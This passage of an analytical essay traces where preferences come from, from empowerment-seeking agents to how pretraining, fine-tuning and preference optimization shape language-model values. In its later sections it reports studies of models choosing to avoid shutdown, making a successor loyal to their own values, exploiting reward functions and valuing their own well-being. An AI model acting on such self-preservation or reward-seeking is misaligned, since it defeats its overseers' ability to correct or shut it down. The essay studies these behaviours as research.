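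Learned values then spread from one concept to another. In Wang's example, a child first comes to value her mother's approval, and the word "courage" gains value because her mother praises brave acts. When two connected concepts are active together, each one changes by

β × η × (the other concept's value − its own value),

where β is the rate of spread and η, between 0 and 1, is its efficiency. Suppose approval is worth 0.8, "courage" is worth 0, β is 0.2 and η is 0.9. "Courage" gains 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144.

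According to Wang, some value disappears whenever η is below 1, and this is how a learned value dies out when no inborn reward follows. But if the connection runs both ways, the equation keeps the total at 0.8, because approval loses exactly the 0.144 that "courage" gains. A lower η only slows the spread. The intended loss of 0.016 would require approval to lose the full 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 while "courage" gained 0.144. Even with that easy repair, a concept that was active on its own would never lose its value. For example, a bell that no longer came before food could stay attractive forever unless it was connected to something of lower value.

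The only experiment is the simulation with food, home, an intruder and pain. Wang supplied all four concepts and the inborn reactions to two of them, so the simulation can't show that an agent would form such concepts itself. Wang also applies the theory to grief, humor and advertising, without measuring how people react. For slogans, Wang assumes as an illustration that each word passes on 90% of its value, so a three-word slogan keeps 73% and a nine-word one keeps 39%.

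### Keeping options open

Thomas Ringstrom's Self-Preserving Agent has no reward signal and no list of things to like. It values having options, which researchers call empowerment and measure by how much influence an agent's actions have on what it will later observe. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) traces the idea to a search for a utility function that would help an organism survive but work from moment to moment. An animal can't learn from its own death, so it needs some earlier sign that things are going badly.

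In the simplest case, where the agent knows what each action will do,

empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable states the agent can reach).

An agent that can reach eight such states has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3. A dead agent can only stay in one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

Earlier simulations had shown that seeking more options can keep an agent alive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes an agent in a world of blocks and lava. The agent had no penalty for dying, but it usually left alone the blocks holding back the lava. It also built a bridge, although it only looked for the next step that would give it more options. In another run, it ended up on an island it had made in the lava.

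Ringstrom added a body with needs. If the agent doesn't meet them, it gets stuck in a state it can't leave, which plays the part of death. Before choosing a plan, the agent works out how its options would change:

valence of a plan = empowerment after the plan − empowerment now.

Suppose a hungry agent has enough energy to reach 4 states, which gives it an empowerment of 2. After a meal it could reach 16, for an empowerment of 4, so eating has a valence of 2. If it rests, it starves and its empowerment falls to 0, so resting has a valence of −2. The agent eats, although it was given no reward for food. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this work and applies the same measure to possessions, such as a key that opens new parts of a simulated world.

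Ringstrom represents each need as a state with its own limits. Once the agent's stomach is full, another meal opens up no further states, so the meal has no value. By contrast, an agent that adds up rewards for each unit of food has a reason to go on eating forever.

Ringstrom's agent has no initial weights on particular things, but its preference for more options over fewer is itself an initial weight, which it did not choose, just as the infant in the worked model did not choose to like milk. Unlike the infant, the agent has no inborn weight on food and derives the value of food from how its body works. It still ranks plans by a number and picks the highest, and Ringstrom decided what the number would measure. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes empowerment as a "universal utility". If the sign of the number were reversed, the agent would prefer plans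 that left it with fewer options and would head for death.

The agent begins with this weight even if the weight isn't arbitrary. A defender might argue that any agent that wanted fewer options would soon be gone. That is a good reason to build the weight in, just as natural selection is a good explanation of hunger, which is also built in.

Leaving out the reward signal may not change much either. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) argues that the problem of staying alive can be restated as ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular reward function. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive collects the most reward by living as long as possible. Ringstrom's agent isn't quite equivalent to that one, because a long life can leave an agent with few options, as it may for a prisoner with good medical care.

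The designer also has to decide how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that maximizes its options over a short period will generally act differently from one that considers a long period (*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, 2025). An animal has more options over the next two minutes in an open field than in its burrow, but it may have more over the next two days if it stays hidden. The designer must also choose which states count as different, because an agent that distinguished a thousand shades of blue could gain a lot of empowerment from a paint box.

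*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) defends designs of this general kind. It argues that an agent has values of its own only if they are grounded in its own persistence, and suggests that machines may cheat their reward functions so often because someone else supplied the rewards. Yet rats have values of their own, and Valenstein's hungry rats still chose saccharin over glucose. Any agent that relies on an imperfect signal of its condition can pursue the signal at the expense of the condition, regardless of where the signal came from.

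An agent that tracked its options accurately wouldn't make the rats' mistake, because saccharin doesn't give it the energy to do anything more. But it would need a model of what food does to its body and what its body can do in the world. A newborn has no such model, and Samuelson and Swinkels argued that selection can't easily build one in. Empowerment therefore seems unlikely to be the source of an animal's first weights on food, though another of its first weights could resemble empowerment. The newborns who became upset when their sucking stopped controlling a voice may have wanted to affect the world, as well as wanting milk and warmth.

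## Where the first preferences of language models come from

A newborn has likes and dislikes but no model of the world. A language model, a program that learns to continue text, has already learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes by the time anyone asks what it prefers. But it has no body that could go hungry or get hurt, so if it has preferences, they can't have begun with innate affects of its own.

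### Three stages of training

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable connection strengths, which start out random. Developers usually train it in three stages.

1. **Pretraining.** The network takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (more exactly, word fragment). Training then adjusts the connections to make the actual next word more probable. If the text is "The soup was too" and the network gives "hot" a probability of 0.2, the error is −log 0.2, or 1.61. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.3 reduces the error to 1.20.
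2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The same procedure continues on a smaller set of example conversations, in which an assistant answers questions and follows instructions.
3. **Preference optimization.** Training now uses judgments about which answers are better. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it makes the better of two given answers more probable and the worse one less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and high-scoring answers become more probable.

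Reinforcement learning is the part of this process that most resembles operant learning, and it has a weakness similar to that of the infant who stopped squirming toward her bottle. One common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the model gives the same answer ten times, all ten get the same score and the model doesn't change, even if a better answer exists.

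A fixed rule determines how each training text or score changes the model, so the model doesn't choose its preferences at any stage and there is no regress. It is less clear when anything like a utility weight first appears.

### Preferences learned by predicting text

After pretraining, a model can continue a general's speech in favor of war or a pacifist's letter against it. It gives "I want war" a high probability in the speech and "I want peace" a high probability in the letter, so neither probability shows what the model wants. But developers use the model to continue the words of one character, an AI assistant. The way its training text describes AI may affect what it predicts that character will do.

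Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (connection strengths). The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI. For the other two, they added invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

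They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them bad. In one scenario, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own values. The bad action in each scenario would help an AI with almost any goal, for instance by keeping it from being shut down. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

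| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad option 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% are weak evidence of any preference, although strong preferences in opposite directions could average out to the same figures. The scores of 9% and 6% are much better evidence, because that model reliably chose one kind of action over another, even in scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. It had never received a reward.

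So pretraining alone can produce something that works like a utility weight. Unlike a newborn's liking for sugar, however, this weight seems to depend on the character the model is playing. If the researchers had told the same model that it was a villain in a film, it would presumably have chosen differently.

The effect lasted through fine-tuning and DPO. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from the documents about well-behaved AIs. But after the same later training, the model that had learned about badly behaved AIs chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

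### What the later stages change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through the two later stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and the researchers agreed with 92% of the classifications they checked.

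Fine-tuning had a large and fast effect. When one Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. This difference matches the training data, since about 72% of the relevant conversations in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of the relevant examples in Alpaca were supportive. The people who assembled these collections mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

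Preference optimization usually changed the models' positions less. With a popular set of preferred and rejected answers, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.02 and PPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 0.11. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, which seems too strong, since a third method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected answers, which differed mostly in style, such as length or tone, and seldom in the position they took.

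To test this explanation, researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answer was the supportive one, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO still changed almost nothing, probably because it penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model, and it changed more when the penalty was smaller. So the later stage can create or strengthen a preference if the paired examples take opposite sides and the method allows the model to change.

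The order of the training stages matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied the share of examples giving one group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and used five combinations of fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

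The models exaggerated the imbalance in their examples. For instance, if 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model then sides with the Democrats 90% of the time, it has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it doesn't arise only because a model that always gives its most probable answer turns a 70% tendency into 100%. The exaggeration became much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The preferences also spread, though less strongly, to survey questions that the training hadn't covered.

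A preference from the first stage could affect how firmly a model held a later one. The researchers compared Llama models that all favored Democratic answers after two stages, and told them to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that had first learned Democratic answers switched on 14%, and models that had first learned Republican answers switched on only 2%, even though their preference had already been reversed once. When the researchers instead partly undid the changes from the final stage of training, the models that had first learned Republican answers switched on 59% of the questions, compared with 1% for the models that had favored Democrats all along. Their first preference had apparently survived the second stage, much as an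 animal's original learning partly survives extinction.

The effects of pretraining lasted in one experiment, while fine-tuning quickly set the models' positions in another, but the two experiments measured different things. Fine-tuning examples often touch on immigration and seldom on whether an AI should avoid shutdown. Tice and colleagues note that their later training mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, not with AIs that deceive people or seek power. The simplest reading is that a model first gives weight to something when its training covers it, and that later stages change that weight mainly if they cover it again.

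This reading doesn't explain one of Liu and colleagues' results. They had models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer math problems and other ordinary questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers alone. The smaller models picked up some of the leanings, although the answers contained no explicit opinions on the survey questions. Operant and classical conditioning don't explain how someone could acquire a political preference from correct and incorrect arithmetic.

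### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's dispositions without becoming the thing it wants. He was discussing methods such as PPO, in which a reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely. In his example, a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about the trash while it works, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin.

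Suppose the robot then learns that a button produces the reward. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, since past rewards have strengthened its decisions about trash, not buttons. If it can plan ahead, it also has a reason not to press, because pressing would strengthen button-pressing and leave more trash on the floor. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward with the task left undone to having the task done without the reward.

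The shard theory he developed with Pope applies this idea to people. It describes their values as shards, or influences that depend on context. According to CHAI, the theory explains a range of human biases and quirks by how these shards behave. On this view, a trained language model would also have many separate tendencies, each active in certain contexts, rather than one goal of getting a high score.

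One argument for the opposing view is that some learning methods, with enough exploration, provably find whatever behavior earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs require conditions that real agents don't meet. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and people can avoid cocaine even though it would be very rewarding.

A second argument, that training keeps whatever earns the most reward and an agent that wants reward will earn a lot of it, applies equally to wanting anything that always comes with reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then wanting red objects works just as well as wanting reward. Similarly, natural selection favored animals with many offspring, and they came to want food and warmth.

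The best argument is specific to language models, which have already learned about rewards and scoring from their pretraining text. Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward early in training, so there were none to strengthen. In 2025 Turner acknowledged that he hadn't understood this difference when he wrote the essay, and that reinforcement learning may well strengthen such thoughts in language models. Varied training could strengthen them a lot. If a model practices ten tasks ten times each, the thought "this is how to write a sonnet" can help in only ten trials, but "what will get a high score here?" might help in all hundred.

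Recent experiments give each side some indirect support. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that a model can acquire dispositions from text about AI before it receives any reward. The researchers mention that this text includes research on AIs that exploit flaws in their reward functions. A model could therefore begin reinforcement learning expecting an AI assistant to seek reward, but the researchers didn't test this disposition separately.

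*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides weak evidence for Turner's view. Seven models wrote essays and other texts for what the instructions described as a competition, and the texts were noticeably better when an added appeal stressed how important it was to do well. A model that mainly wanted the highest score should already have been doing its best without the appeal. The evidence is weak because a competition described in a prompt is not the reward from training. Neither experiment let a model choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, which is the choice in Turner's definition.

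### A utility function fitted to a model's choices

Even if training does give models preferences, they may not be consistent enough to form a utility function. In 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

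They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a difference into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.2, and both variances are 0.32, the difference is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the model should choose x 84% of the time.

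GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its preferred option 92% of the time on pairs that hadn't been used for fitting, compared with 50.3% for an imitation model that answered at random. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, generally had more consistent preferences, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes.

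These results don't show when the preferences formed, because nearly all the models had already been fine-tuned as chat assistants. More capable models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect the reason is overlapping pretraining text. But fine-tuning data can overlap too. WildChat, for instance, consists of conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, so models trained on it may share that chatbot's leanings.

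### Wording, order and effort

If a model has a utility function, its preferences should stay the same however the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and changed the labels from A and B to Red and Blue. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. However, the researchers were testing their own claim, used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and always asked for a choice between two outcomes.

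The order of the options sometimes strongly affected the choice. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always picked option A, whichever that was. The researchers' method counts this as ten choices for each outcome and records indifference. They argue that always picking A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Two results support this. GPT-4o chose the same outcome in both orders when they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000, and across many models the utilities fitted better after they averaged over both orders. This convincingly explains what the average measures, but most people ask a model only once, and then the order decides any close choice.

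Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent strengths of preference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for things in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that she would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also estimate that she would pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. They asked about a person's preferences, not the model's own, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But it suggests that utilities fitted to one kind of question may not predict the answers to another.

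A more serious doubt is whether the preferences affect anything except answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the forced-choice test on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had each model write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a text won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked high or low, such as saving lives in one country or another. Other models judged the texts without knowing what was at stake.

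| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Appeal to do well against no appeal | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 41% |

The first result is what we would expect by chance. The models could write better, as the second row shows, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly didn't make them do so. They did write worse when success would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so training may have strengthened this disposition directly.

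Parkinson's rats learned to press a new lever for a cue they had come to value, but these language models did nothing comparable for the outcomes they ranked highest. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But naming a painting is still only reporting a preference. The preferences may be real but limited to such contexts, which would be consistent with shard theory. If a utility weight has to affect what an agent works for, most of the fitted numbers have not yet been shown to be utility weights.

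### The comparison with an infant

Nothing in a language model corresponds closely to an innate affect. Prediction error is present from the start of pretraining, but it doesn't rank states of the world as better or worse. A description of torture produces a low error if its words are easy to predict. The scoring program in reinforcement learning is a better candidate, because it marks some results as good, as the inborn circuits do in Byrnes's model. However, it is usually introduced only after the model has learned its concepts, and developers can remove it when training ends. An infant's tongue, by contrast, detects sugar before she knows what sugar is and continues to do so all her life.

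Language models also have nothing like hunger. The salt-deficient rats reversed their response to a lever within a day because their bodies had changed. GPT-4o mini's utilities barely changed as Mazeika and colleagues gave it more and more unrelated text about software. New text can change what a model is talking about, but the model has no blood sugar or temperature that could move away from a set point.

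Reinforcement has a counterpart in language model training, since a reward can make a behavior more frequent without the model comparing any outcomes. But much of the training is closer to a child copying her parents, because in pretraining and fine-tuning the model learns to produce what someone else wrote. Any ends it copies must have started with someone else, largely the people whose writing it learned from. They praised food and complained of pain because they had bodies, so the regress for the model's preferences may end in human affects.

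The closest thing to salience in a language model is GPT-4o's tendency to choose option A in close decisions, regardless of how good or likely that option is. But a language model has little need to use salience in place of probability, because it has learned from a great deal of text how often things happen, whereas a newborn has to act before she has any such knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models assigned gambles utilities closer to the expected utility of the prizes. Those models could take account of the odds even when the question didn't state them.

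A positive weight on physical well-being has no direct counterpart in language models either, though a model could give weight to its own continued existence. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. A model could plausibly learn such a weight from text, because stories and research papers often describe AIs that resist shutdown. When Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in pretraining, their models also chose options such as avoiding shutdown at a different rate, though the published averages combine these choices with other bad behavior.

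A model could also give weight to its own survival as a means to other goals, since it has to keep running to finish almost any task. An infant's dislike of pain, by contrast, doesn't depend on stories or plans. A model that ranks its own survival highly in a questionnaire might not do anything to secure it. Researchers could test this by offering models continued operation in return for better work, as Zhou and Ackerman did with saved lives as the reward.
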